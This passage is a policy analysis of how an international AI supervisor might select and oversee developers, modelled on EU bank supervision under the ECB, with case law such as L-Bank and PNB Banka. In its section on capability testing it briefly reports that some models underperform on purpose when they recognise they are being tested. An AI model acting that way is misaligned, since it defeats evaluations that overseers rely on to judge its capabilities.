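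Accounting is the weak point of a test based on research spending. The same data centres serve a company's customers and train its models, so the company has some freedom in how much of their cost it counts as research. A government could also give a favoured developer free computing time, which would not appear in the developer's spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models. That is probably true of which companies lead, but less true of the dollar figure. If recent trends continue, Epoch expects the hardware for the largest single training run to cost about $200 billion by 2030, and $30 billion even in its cautious scenario. A $1 billion threshold would be low by comparison, though a company that copies the leaders cheaply could still spend less than that.

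### Tested capability

Governments worry about what AI systems can do, so testing capabilities would be the most direct way to identify significant developers. Tests would catch a strong model even if its developer had spent little. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The AI Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and uses 10^25 FLOP as a shortcut. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that California has to reassess its definition only once a year, and wants the US Congress to commission a definition that follows the capabilities relevant to each risk.

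Nobody can properly test a model for dangerous capabilities until it exists, but some of the risks arise during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under stricter supervision, the company gains by not looking for one. In addition, researchers have shown that some models can perform below their ability when they recognise that they are being tested.

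The quality of a test depends on the tester's access. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and weighting each hour by access. The placeholder weights are 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. Developers usually give outside testers less access than they give their own teams, so an international supervisor would need the power to demand full access before it could rely on its test results.

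A test that compares a developer's models with the best current ones never goes out of date, but someone has to keep running it. The alternative is to rely on judgment without a published test. The US government now regularly holds back new frontier models on criteria that it has not specified, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The ECB has similar discretion over banks of national importance, but a bank can challenge its decision in court.

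### Number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel to the SSM than the AI Act is, because it divides supervision between two levels by number of users. The European Commission enforces the Act's heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. National authorities supervise smaller services.

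A user count measures reach, so it suits harms that grow with the audience, such as a popular assistant misleading people or ceasing to work. It is a poor measure of what thieves could do with a stolen model, or of what a developer does with a model that only its staff can use. It would also miss a company that sells mainly to businesses, because those businesses' customers may use its models without appearing in its figures.

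The companies count their own users, and people can disagree about who is a user. Zalando, a German online shop, challenged the Commission's count of its customers in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025. An AI developer could dispute more, such as whether someone who uses its model through another company's app is its user.

The legal threshold changes only with the EU's population, but use of AI products grows much faster. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, and about 120 million in the six months to September, well over twice the threshold.

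### Scored risk

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will use a risk score to decide which financial firms it supervises directly. It will choose them in 2027 and start supervising them in 2028, according to AMLA (2026). Freshfields' *Will you be directly supervised by AMLA?* explains that an eligible firm must operate in at least six member states and have a "high" residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after its own controls. Its business in other states must also be a "material part" of the whole, according to ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, so a token branch does not count.

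AMLA will start with up to 40 firms and repeat the selection every three years, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. The cap is the most useful feature for AI supervision. The ECB has to supervise every bank that meets its criteria, whereas AMLA's legislators first decided how many firms a new authority could handle. A new AI supervisor would also be able to handle only a limited number of firms in its early years.

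Agence Europe's *AMLA will directly supervise forty of EU's most complex and risky* reports that national supervisors and AMLA will base the scores on the same data points and criteria, a method AMLA's chair has described as a significant step towards convergence. National supervisors had until 15 August 2026 to collect the data for a provisional list of eligible firms, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA reporting package for selection of entities for direct supervision*. AI supervisors have no common data of this kind. AMLA's scheme is evidence that governments will accept selection by risk, but AMLA has yet to supervise anyone, so it is too early to know whether the selection works.

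Mehta has proposed a formula for scoring AI models. It multiplies a model's effective training compute, which accounts for improvements in training methods, by two factors between 0 and 1. One is the model's autonomy compared with the most autonomous system of the day, and the other is its reach compared with the most widely used system. A model with 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach scores 5 × 10^25. A model with a tenth of that compute, 10^26 FLOP, but maximum autonomy and reach scores 10^26, twice as much.

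Because the formula multiplies capability by reach, a very capable model that its developer keeps isolated would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum for reach above a certain level of capability, and would have the score recalculated whenever the reach changes. Both factors stay up to date because they are measured against current leaders. Mehta uses the score to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be, and proposes a separate label, "Systemically Important AI Institution", for laboratories whose failure would have wide effects. The formula's main disadvantage is that a company could contest each number in it, so using the score to divide companies between two supervisors would invite more litigation than using a balance sheet does.

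### Ten developers compared

The next table applies three thresholds to ten developers: California's 10^26 FLOP, California's $500 million in revenue, applied separately, and the Digital Services Act's 45 million EU users. It also applies the banking rule that the three largest firms in each state are significant, with size measured by the largest training run. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates up to mid-2025. Revenue is for 2025 and includes affiliates. For Mistral and Moonshot, which are private companies, the table relies on press reports that put their sales below the threshold. A company meets the user threshold if any service in its group has enough EU users.

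| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 45 million EU users | Three largest at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes (X) | Yes |
| Anthropic (US) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 6.4 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes (ChatGPT search) | Yes |
| Meta (US) | 5.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes (Facebook) | No |
| Google (US) | 5.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes (Google Search) | No |
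| ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes (TikTok) | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon (US) | None listed | No | Yes | Yes (Amazon Store) | No |
| Alibaba (China) | None listed | No | Yes | Yes (AliExpress) | No |
| Moonshot (China) | None listed | No | No | No | No |

Two companies meet the compute test, eight meet the revenue test, seven meet the user test and five qualify under the national ranking. Nine of the ten companies would come under the international supervisor if meeting one test were enough, as it is for banks, but only xAI would if a company had to meet all four.

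Some of the results are plainly wrong for the purpose. Amazon and Alibaba pass two tests because they run large retail businesses. Anthropic, one of the two companies above 10^26 FLOP, fails the user test. Google ranks fifth among the American developers by training compute, partly because Epoch gave no figure for its newer Gemini models. That ranking would also include the Saudi oil producer Aramco, which is outside the ten and trained a model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

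Applied to AI, the top-three rule would cover developers far from the frontier in most states, so it would need a minimum size, like the €5 billion floor in the GDP test for banks. The rule might still help persuade smaller states to join, since each could expect the central body to be familiar with its leading developer.

The compute column would look different at the end of 2026. Forecasts put two or three dozen models above 10^26 FLOP by now, and most of the ten companies have probably crossed that threshold. Only two had crossed it by mid-2025, so it may no longer separate the leaders from the rest.

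### Downloadable models

Moonshot fails every test in the table, yet by December 2026 it had made the best downloadable model in the world. A model is downloadable when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, calculates from test scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable model from the United States, was about six months behind.

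The ECB's timetable would be too slow to deal with a gap of three months. Under the annual review, a bank that crosses a threshold in February 2025 normally changes supervisor only in January 2027. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A scheme for AI would have to require notice before a large training run, as Belfield proposes, or rely on planned spending, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause.

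Even a fast supervisor would need to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, it can still question the company, fine it or forbid its next release, but it cannot recall the copies or stop other people from removing the safeguards. Bank supervision has no close equivalent, because a bank that has made bad loans still holds them, and its supervisor can still make it raise capital against them.

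For Ball and Ramakrishnan, perhaps the more worrying objection to regulating companies is that supervising the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think supervision would still be necessary, because the leading developers would go on creating new risks. They admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. In their view, restrictions on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close cooperation between states, so they put more faith in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

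### Whether a moving threshold helps

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds that move with the frontier. The rule would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. By Epoch's mid-2025 estimates, the largest run was Grok-3's, which set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cover xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, but not the other five companies in the table. This list is more sensible than any the four tests produced, although OpenAI, Meta and Google exceed the threshold by less than the average error in the estimates Epoch derives from test scores.

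The number of models also stays manageable. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, and Epoch's main scenario has 11 in 2030. Belfield assumes that the threshold will rise so that it covers only a few systems, and thinks international rules could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. If the founding agreement included a formula, governments would not have to renegotiate the threshold every year, which the EU's experience suggests they would otherwise need to do.

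A moving threshold identifies the leading developers, but a model does not become safer because a larger one exists. Suppose the largest run took 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. If compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, the largest run will reach 10^28 FLOP about 18 months later and the threshold will rise to 10^27. A new model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be in scope at the start of that period and out of scope at the end, with the same abilities. Kumar and Manning say that choosing between fixed and moving thresholds depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier. For cyberattacks the distance may matter more, because defenders can use the newer models. For biological weapons the absolute amount probably matters more, because protecting a population takes much longer than updating software.

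A moving compute line also covers only some of the developers behind the leaders. At that rate of growth, a developer three months behind and using equally efficient methods would need about 70% of the leaders' compute, well above the line. A developer that caught up through better methods, or by training on the leaders' outputs, might need less than a tenth and fall below it. A moving capability test would be more likely to cover such a developer. On Raschka's figures, a rule covering any developer within six months of the best model would have included Moonshot, and Amazon would have been at the six-month cutoff.

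A moving compute threshold could decide which companies the international supervisor examines continuously, while a fixed capability test could apply to any developer, however small, before it publishes a model's weights. The test would not cover models that are already public. Because smaller developers outnumber the leaders, most companies subject to the test would remain under national authorities, so the international supervisor would need some power over how those authorities carry it out.

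## Who holds final authority over the smaller firms

If an international supervisor examined only the leading AI developers, national authorities would test the others, and the two levels would eventually disagree about one of the smaller firms. Whose view prevails depends on which level has authority over that firm. Under delegation, the central body has authority over every firm, and national authorities do part of the work for it. Under partition, states hand over authority for only the largest firms and keep it for the rest.

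Delegation and partition usually look the same in practice, because in either case a national official reads the small bank's accounts and signs the decisions about it. They differ when the centre wants to act and the state does not. Under delegation, the centre can use its existing powers to send inspectors into a small bank or take over its supervision. Under partition, any such step would intrude on the state's authority, so the states would need to have expressly agreed to it, and a court would probably read that agreement narrowly.

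The text that governments adopted to create the SSM gives some support to both views, and in 2019 the EU's highest court decided in favour of delegation.

### An ambiguous regulation

The Council of the European Union made the ECB "exclusively competent" for nine supervisory tasks in relation to "all" banks in the participating states (SSM Regulation, Article 4(1)). The tasks include licensing banks, vetting the buyers of large stakes in them, enforcing capital rules, checking managers and intervening early when a bank is in trouble. The list does not distinguish between banks by size, which supports the view that national authorities supervise the smaller ones under power delegated by the ECB.

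Article 6 then divides the work. For less significant banks, national authorities are to "carry out and be responsible for" six of the nine tasks and to adopt "all relevant supervisory decisions". The ECB keeps licensing, the vetting of large stakes and the coordination of supervision for conglomerates that combine banking with other finance. This division favours partition, because most people would assume that an authority responsible for a task and its decisions also holds the power. But Article 6(5) allows the ECB to instruct national authorities, inspect any of their banks and take over a bank's supervision at any time.

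Bobić, a lawyer at the Court of Justice of the European Union, writes in the book chapter *The Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2024) that the regulation is inconclusive on whether the ECB delegates tasks or shares them. Bobić attributes the awkward structure to a compromise over small banks, which was needed because the law required every government's support.

### The L-Bank case

The lawsuit that settled the question was brought by L-Bank (Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg), a development bank above the €30 billion threshold and wholly owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In June 2014 the ECB told L-Bank to expect direct supervision, and L-Bank answered that particular circumstances justified leaving its supervision to the German authorities. The ECB classed it as significant in September. The ECB's internal review board found that decision lawful in November, and in January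 2015 the ECB replaced it with a new decision to the same effect. L-Bank sued two months later.

The bank argued in part that it was low-risk. The ECB replied that a bank's risk profile is irrelevant to which tier it belongs in, and that the ECB did not have to prove German supervision inadequate before taking over. This reply is consistent with a test based on size, and it means that a large bank cannot return to national supervision by taking less risk.

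In court, L-Bank argued that the Council had given the ECB exclusive competence over significant banks only, so the national authorities kept their own competence over the rest. It also relied on proportionality, the principle that EU bodies may do no more than their aims require. If German supervisors could achieve the regulation's aims at least as well as the ECB, it argued, direct ECB supervision was unnecessary and the bank should stay under German supervision.

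The burden of proof therefore depended on who held the authority. The ECB had to show why it needed to take power from the states only if they still held it. Otherwise, L-Bank had to show why it deserved an exception.

The EU's General Court dismissed L-Bank's case in May 2017, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its appeal on 8 May 2019. The latter judgment, *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019), starts from the word "all" in Article 4(1). Because the article does not distinguish between large and small banks, the judges held that the ECB alone is competent for the listed tasks at every bank. In their view, Article 6 only organises the work. National authorities assist the ECB, under its control, through "a decentralised implementation of some of those tasks".

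To qualify for the exception, a bank above a threshold therefore has to show that its national authority would achieve the regulation's aims better than the ECB would, not just equally well. L-Bank had argued mainly that German supervision was sufficient. It claimed only late in the proceedings, and without evidence, that German supervision would be better because of the variety of laws and authorities the bank dealt with. The judges rejected L-Bank's complaint that the test demanded an impossible proof, although no ordinary lender had the exception in September 2025.

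### Objections to the ruling

Critics of the judgment argue from the wording that an authority "responsible for" a task does more than assist with it. The regulation does speak of national authorities assisting the ECB, but in Article 6(3), a general provision about preparing and carrying out the ECB's acts. The paragraph written specifically for less significant banks uses the stronger phrase. The Court answers that Article 6 cannot take away the authority that Article 4 gives the ECB. The opening words of Article 4(1), "Within the framework of Article 6", are vague enough to support either side.

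The objection based on the EU treaties is stronger. The treaty article behind the SSM allows governments to confer "specific tasks" in bank supervision on the ECB, and the regulation repeats the phrase in its title. If the ECB has authority over nearly all prudential supervision of every bank, the word "specific" limits little. Defenders can reply that Article 4(1) is still a closed list, which leaves consumer protection and the prevention of money laundering to other authorities.

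In July 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the regulation on a strict reading, under which governments had not fully transferred supervision to the ECB and national authorities kept their own powers over less significant banks. Its disagreement with the EU Court of Justice has changed little in daily supervision, since both courts accept the powers that Article 6 gives the ECB.

The choice matters to a government mainly because it affects accountability. The German finance ministry has legal and supervisory control over BaFin, the German supervisor, and five members of parliament sit on BaFin's administrative council. If BaFin acts on Germany's authority, those arrangements cover all its work on small banks. If it carries out the ECB's tasks, part of the responsibility lies with an institution that the German parliament does not control. Before the appeal ruling, national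 auditors seem to have accepted that the ECB delegates these tasks. The Task Force on European Banking Union, a group of state audit offices that included Germany's, wrote that national authorities supervise less significant banks "on behalf of the ECB".

### What the ECB can do about a less significant bank

Winning the argument about competence did not give the ECB any new instruments. It has those that the regulation lists.

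| Instrument | What the ECB may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations, guidelines and general instructions | Tell national authorities how to perform their tasks and use their powers | Instructions cover groups or categories of bank |
| Notice of procedures | Learn of important national procedures and ask the authority to look further into particular points | Minor procedures fall outside the duty to notify |
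| Draft decisions | See important drafts and express its views | The national authority decides |
| Information requests | Demand information from the bank, its staff and its contractors, and reports from the national authority | The ECB must share what it obtains from a bank with the national authority |
| Investigations and inspections | Examine books and enter premises, without warning the bank if necessary | The ECB must notify the national authority first, and some states require a judge's approval |
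| Takeover | Supervise the bank itself | Only where consistently high standards require it, and after consulting the national authority unless that authority asked for the takeover |

Suppose a national authority drafts a decision requiring a small bank to hold one percentage point of extra capital, and the ECB thinks it should be three. The ECB can tell the authority it disagrees, ask it to do more work, send its own inspectors, or issue a general instruction on how to set capital for banks of that kind. But it cannot change the figure itself. If the authority persists, the ECB has to accept the decision or take over supervision of the bank.

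When a state outside the euro joins the SSM by agreement, its supervisor must follow ECB instructions about an individual bank, normally with at least 48 hours to comply. Bulgaria was the last state under that arrangement, until it adopted the euro in January 2026. The Council could have given the ECB a similar power over less significant banks inside the euro area. It did not, presumably because national supervisors would have been left with little more than administrative work if the ECB could rewrite every decision they made.

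### Licences for every bank

Delegation goes furthest in licensing, where the ECB takes the decision whatever the bank's size. Article 14 sets out the procedure:

1. The founders apply to the national authority of the state where they want to set up the bank.
2. The national authority checks the application against national law. If it falls short, the authority rejects it, and the ECB has no decision to take.
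3. If the application passes, the national authority drafts a decision to grant the licence and sends it to the ECB and the applicant.
4. The ECB has ten working days to object, and can extend this period once, by the same length, in justified cases. It may object only if the application fails a condition in EU law, and it must give its reasons in writing.
5. If the ECB does not object in time, the law treats the draft as the ECB's own decision. The national authority then informs the applicant.

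A new bank therefore needs approval from both the national authority and the ECB, so a government cannot license a favoured firm over the ECB's objection. The ECB has only ten working days to examine a bank, so it relies heavily on the national authority's file.

The ECB can withdraw a bank's licence on its own initiative after consulting the national authority, or on that authority's proposal. It must give national authorities time to try a rescue or an orderly closure. If those authorities are in charge of closing failed banks, they can object that a withdrawal would disrupt the closure or endanger financial stability, and the ECB then waits for a period the two sides agree on. If the ECB finds that the national authorities have not taken the steps needed for stability, the withdrawal takes effect at once.

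The ECB received 14 licence applications in 2025, down from 29 in 2021, and most of the licensing procedures concerned new small banks. One applicant withdrew after a negative assessment. Licensing conditions still vary because each state adds its own to the EU minimum. *Detailed Assessment of Observance* (Narain, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), the International Monetary Fund's latest review of euro area bank supervision, describes this as an extra layer of complexity for the ECB.

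Purchases of large stakes in any bank follow a similar route, and the ECB's final authority over them limits what national courts can review. On a proposal from the Bank of Italy, the ECB blocked Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, from acquiring a large holding in a bank because he had been convicted of tax fraud. Berlusconi challenged the Bank of Italy's proposal in Italian courts and the ECB's decision in the EU courts. The Court of Justice held that only EU courts could review the case, including the Italian proposal, since the final decision belonged to the ECB. Bobić notes that the ruling left open what should happen if a national draft breaks national law. Less significant banks have a further difficulty, because the court they must go to depends on which authority decided and how much discretion it had.

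### How the oversight has worked

The ECB has mostly relied on persuasion. Narain and colleagues report that it compares national authorities, urges those whose results look unusual to change, and seldom uses formal instructions. They judge that this has spread good practice, and that oversight of the smaller banks has improved considerably since the previous review in 2018. However, a few authorities do not use the common software for annual bank reviews, some set slightly different priorities from those the SSM has agreed, and the scores and capital requirements that authorities give their banks are still not fully consistent.

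The early differences were much wider. In the Task Force on European Banking Union, the audit offices of Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands examined how national authorities supervised small banks in the SSM's first years. Three of the five looked at supervision in practice. The Dutch supervisor fully assessed the capital and liquidity of every small bank each year, and tended to demand extra capital from each of them immediately. Until 2015, German supervisors first told a bank to fix its organisation and demanded more capital only if it failed to comply. They also reviewed every bank annually, but relied heavily on external auditors, and might carry out a special inspection of a low-risk bank of little systemic importance only once in 12 years. Finland's law implementing the relevant EU directive let its supervisor impose measures in only some of the cases the directive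 covers.

Some of this variety was reasonable, because Germany had more than 1,600 banks to supervise and the Netherlands about 160. The auditors asked for a balance between common standards and national circumstances. But they found that the supervisors in Cyprus, Germany and the Netherlands did not assess whether their work at individual small banks had been effective, so nobody could show that one approach was better than another. A common method for the annual review was due to apply from 2018.

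Persuasion can also be slow. In its 2024 report on smaller banks, the ECB described rising bad loans in their property and small-business lending. A common guideline on how much those banks should set aside against old bad loans followed only in December 2025, several years after the ECB began applying a similar approach to significant banks. The national authorities helped draft it, which takes time but probably makes them more willing to apply it.

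When a less significant bank gets into trouble, its national authority must notify the ECB, and the two usually form a contact group. The national authority remains in charge of the crisis, but the ECB has to be ready because it alone can withdraw the licence. There were 11 such notifications in 2025, about one for every 170 less significant banks, and 14 contact groups were active, two more than in 2024. National authorities started licence withdrawals for one bank in Germany and one in Austria. One had become insolvent, and the other was in insolvency proceedings and had seriously breached money laundering and governance rules. The ECB judged no significant bank to be failing that year. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of national supervision, because small banks depend on fewer borrowers and one year is too short a period to show much.

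For AI, the most relevant gap is in the supervision of young firms. Narain and colleagues point out that newly licensed banks that may grow fast receive no special supervision, although new banks are more likely to fail in their first few years. The ECB now runs an exercise to identify smaller banks whose main business is growing strongly, but the national authority largely decides how to respond unless the ECB takes over the bank's supervision.

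Under delegation, control over the supervision of small banks moved to the ECB faster than scrutiny did, and national auditors found that supervision harder to check. The Dutch supervisor applied the ECB's manual to small banks, but the Dutch audit office could not obtain the parts it needed. Cyprus's auditors received some sections and then had to return them. When supervisors move their files on small banks into the ECB's database, auditors lose access to papers they have a legal right to examine. The Task Force on European Banking Union expected the problem to grow as the ECB issued more common methods.

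### A small AI company plans a very large training run

Suppose a company with 40 employees has trained only modest models, then raises enough money to rent computers for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. It has few users and hardly any revenue, so it belongs to the lower tier.

If authority is partitioned by company size, a smaller company's home state decides whether a training run needs permission and on what conditions. The international supervisor learns of the plan if the state or the company reports it, and gains authority only once the company meets the test for the upper tier. Unless that test counts planned spending or compute, the supervisor gains authority only after the run. Even a test that counts plans depends on the company declaring them honestly, and a home state that wanted a national champion would have little reason to question a low figure.

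Under delegation, the international supervisor could act while the company was still in the lower tier. It could send inspectors and demand information from the company's cloud provider, as the ECB can from a bank's contractors. It could also instruct all national authorities to require certain tests before any run above a given size. If it had only the ECB's powers, however, it could not order this one company to wait. It would have to persuade the national authority to do so or take over direct supervision of the company.

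Licensing would fill that gap only if it covered individual training runs. A bank needs no new licence just because it grows. Similarly, a company licensed when it trained small models could suddenly train a much larger one without new approval. A permit for each run above a threshold could follow the steps of Article 14, with a national authority drafting the decision and the central supervisor able to object.

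Article 14's rule that silence counts as consent would need to change. It is tolerable in banking because the ECB can withdraw a licence later. An AI supervisor could stop a training run halfway, but it could not undo the publication of a finished model. Requiring the central supervisor's approval before any run starts would be safer, though an understaffed supervisor would then hold up every applicant. The number of cases need not be overwhelming. With a threshold that moves with the frontier, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about as many models a year as the ECB received licence applications in 2025.

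Article 14 also allows the ECB to object only on conditions already set in law. Banking law sets many of them, on capital, managers and owners, but governments have no comparable list for a training run. Until they agree on one, a central supervisor would have no valid ground for refusing the company unless it could choose its own grounds, and states would be unlikely to accept that.

The SSM could start work with an unclear text because a court whose rulings bind all the member states could interpret it. The United States and China share no such court, so an AI agreement would have to state outright that the central supervisor has authority over every developer, if that is what the signatories intend. If the wording were vague, the home state would interpret it in its own favour, since it controls the police and the courts where the company operates. Even the ECB needs the national authority's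 help when a bank refuses to let ECB inspectors in.

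## The power to take over any firm

Article 6(5)(b) of the SSM Regulation lets the ECB supervise a small bank itself when it disagrees with the national authority and cannot persuade it. The ECB has used this power at least 16 times since 2014, mostly for banks that were about to qualify for direct supervision anyway rather than to replace a lax national supervisor. A similar scheme for AI would need such a power even more, because every available test would put some developers in the wrong supervisory tier.

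### The legal conditions

The ECB may take over direct supervision of one or more less significant banks "at any time", according to the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, a compilation of the law in force. The only condition is that this must be necessary to ensure that supervisors apply high standards consistently. Because the condition concerns the quality of supervision across the system rather than the health of the bank, the ECB arguably cannot take over a bank merely because it is failing if the national authority treats it as strictly as the ECB would.

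Either the ECB or the national authority can start the process of bringing a bank under direct ECB supervision, but the bank cannot. A national authority that requests this must explain why it is necessary and attach a report on the bank's risks and supervisory history. When the ECB acts on its own initiative, it can demand the same report by a date it sets. It must consult the national authority before deciding but does not need its consent.

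Article 67 of the Framework Regulation lists six factors for the ECB to consider:

1. The bank is close to meeting one of the ordinary tests for significance.
2. The bank has close links with other banks.
3. The bank's parent is based outside the participating states and already has a significant subsidiary or branch inside them.
4. The national authority has not followed the ECB's instructions.
5. The national authority has not complied with the rules that govern the ECB's supervision.
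6. The bank has requested or received indirect help from the euro area's rescue fund.

The list omits bad loans, thin capital and poor management, but it is not exhaustive, and none of its factors obliges the ECB to act. The fourth and fifth factors would let the ECB act against a lax national authority, but the fourth can seldom apply. The ECB can give only general instructions about small banks, and the International Monetary Fund's latest review found that it rarely gives formal instructions, so national authorities have few to disobey.

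### The first eleven takeovers

In a letter to Sven Giegold, a member of the European Parliament, Enria (2020), then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported that the ECB had taken over supervision of 11 less significant banks in seven states up to the first quarter of 2020. There were more than 2,500 such banks.

| Reason for the takeover | Banks | States |
|---|---|---|
| Business moving from Britain after Brexit would soon lift the bank above a threshold | 5 | Germany (3), Ireland (2) |
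| The bank could have returned to national supervision but would soon have qualified again | 3 | Austria, Belgium, Italy |
| The bank was about to join a group that the ECB would supervise | 2 | Estonia, Latvia |
| The national authority asked the ECB to take over a weak bank | 1 | Latvia |

Enria did not say which states the Brexit banks were in, but excluding the other six banks leaves only the three in Germany and the two in Ireland. One of the Irish banks was Barclays Bank Ireland, which the ECB classed as significant in 2018 at the Irish central bank's request. In its guide to significance, the ECB explained that a relocating bank might be under national supervision only briefly before it grew past the threshold. With the national authority's agreement, the ECB could take over in advance and spare the bank a second change of supervisor.

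The three banks in Austria, Belgium and Italy had completed their three years below the thresholds, but their plans would soon have taken them above one again. The ECB therefore kept them rather than hand them back to national supervisors for a short time. The Estonian and Latvian banks were created by a merger that left one subsidiary in each Baltic state. The Lithuanian subsidiary came under ECB supervision as one of its country's three largest banks, so taking over the other two gave the whole group one supervisor instead of three.

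The ECB does not always move early. In 2021 it classed Banca Mediolanum, FinecoBank and the Finnish branch of Danske Bank as significant because their assets had exceeded €30 billion, and set 1 January 2022 as the start of direct supervision. LHV Group of Estonia met the GDP test on 31 December 2021, but according to the ECB its direct supervision was to begin a year later, on 1 January 2023. A year's delay does little harm when a bank is growing steadily under a competent national authority.

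### Takeovers since 2020

The ECB's later notices add at least five takeovers, counting a parent and its subsidiary bank as one. The ECB (2023) classed three companies of the British bank NatWest as significant on 13 November 2023, and it began supervising them directly on 1 January 2024. The other two were Revolut, which came under direct supervision on the same day, and Artea of Lithuania, which the ECB moved to this legal basis at the end of 2025. The changes the ECB published in August 2026 include no new takeover.

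The notice on NatWest doesn't explain the legal articles it cites, but the case fits the first and third factors. RBS Holdings was probably approaching €30 billion in assets. Once it was classed as significant, its sister companies had a foreign parent with a significant bank in the euro area. Both RBS Holdings and Revolut had met an ordinary test by the end of 2024, so if the ECB took over their supervision because it expected them to grow, it was right about both within about a year.

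Neither Enria's letter nor the later notices mention a takeover that the ECB imposed because a national authority was supervising badly. The closest case is the weak Latvian bank.

### PNB Banka

PNB Banka, formerly Norvik Banka, did much of its business with customers outside Latvia, and its largest risks were in Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet states. In 2015 its auditors gave no opinion on its accounts because they had doubts about its asset valuations. The EU General Court's *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022) traces the dispute from February 2016, when the Latvian supervisor restricted the bank's activities and told it to strengthen its capital and stop exceeding the limits on exposure to a single borrower. A 2017 inspection found that the bank had continued to exceed the limits. In September 2017 the bank formally became an institution in crisis, and the Latvian supervisor and the ECB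 formed a joint group to manage it.

That December the bank and its shareholders began arbitration against Latvia under an investment treaty. They claimed that the Latvian supervisor had been excessively strict since late 2015, and that the governor of Latvia's central bank was using his influence over it to seek bribes from them. Prosecutors later charged the governor with taking bribes in connection with a different bank. In July 2018 PNB Banka asked the ECB to investigate and to change the staff supervising it, arguing that the SSM existed to provide more objective supervision than local officials could.

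The ECB thought the Latvian supervisor had been patient, if anything. In October 2018 the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board replied that nothing suggested the measures were excessive. The bank had exceeded the exposure limit for several years, and the Latvian supervisor had repeatedly extended its deadlines and taken no strict measures beyond demanding more capital, recovery measures and more money set aside against losses. The ECB promised to pay close attention but did not announce that it would take over the bank's supervision, although it had been in the crisis group for a year.

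On 30 September 2018 the arbitrators recommended that Latvia refrain from withdrawing the bank's licence over one disputed breach. According to the ECB's later decision to inspect the bank, this prevented the Latvian supervisor from taking the full range of supervisory measures. On 21 December the supervisor asked the ECB to take over, citing the arbitration and the need for effective supervision, as The Baltic Course's *ECB will take over direct supervision of Latvia's PNB Banka* (2019) reported. The ECB could have withdrawn the licence without a takeover, but direct supervision also let it issue the everyday orders that the Latvian supervisor felt unable to give.

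Direct supervision began on 4 April 2019. The ECB's inspectors had been at the bank since 11 March, as the ECB may inspect any less significant bank without taking over its supervision. They finished on 12 August, and three days later the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. A Riga court declared it insolvent in September, and the ECB withdrew its licence on 17 February 2020. The ECB reached its conclusion 133 days after taking over supervision of a bank whose breaches the Latvian supervisor had known about for more than three years. However, the ECB had the advantage that the bank had already missed many deadlines when it took over.

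PNB Banka at first treated the 2019 takeover of its supervision almost as a promotion, and the chairman of its board mentioned its place alongside the hundred or so significant banks. Two months later it sued. In December 2022 the General Court rejected all ten of its arguments, which included misuse of power and a breach of Article 6(5)(b). The bank also challenged the inspection, the loss of its licence and, in a case that also reached the EU Court of Justice, the ECB's refusal to let it buy a large stake in another bank.

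On 1 August 2025, in *PNB Banka v ECB*, the EU Court of Justice dismissed the bank's appeal over the takeover as inadmissible. The bank had complained mainly about its lawyer's difficulties in representing it after the insolvency and had not criticised the General Court's reasoning on the takeover. The judges therefore did not have to decide what makes a takeover "necessary". The litigation lasted more than six years, but it did not delay the takeover, which had taken effect before the bank filed its case.

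### Why the ECB has not used the power against a national authority

The ECB may not need to take over banks because the threat of doing so is enough. A national supervisor would be embarrassed to lose a bank to the ECB, so a warning might persuade it to shorten a deadline or raise a capital requirement. On this account, a low number of takeovers is a sign that the power is working.

Alternatively, the consequences of a contested takeover may deter the ECB. A takeover would amount to a public finding that a national supervisor had failed. National supervisors sit on the Supervisory Board that prepares the ECB's decisions, so they would have to vote against a colleague and might expect the same treatment later. The ECB would then need staff from the criticised authority for the joint supervisory team. It would also become answerable for a bank that might soon fail, as PNB Banka did.

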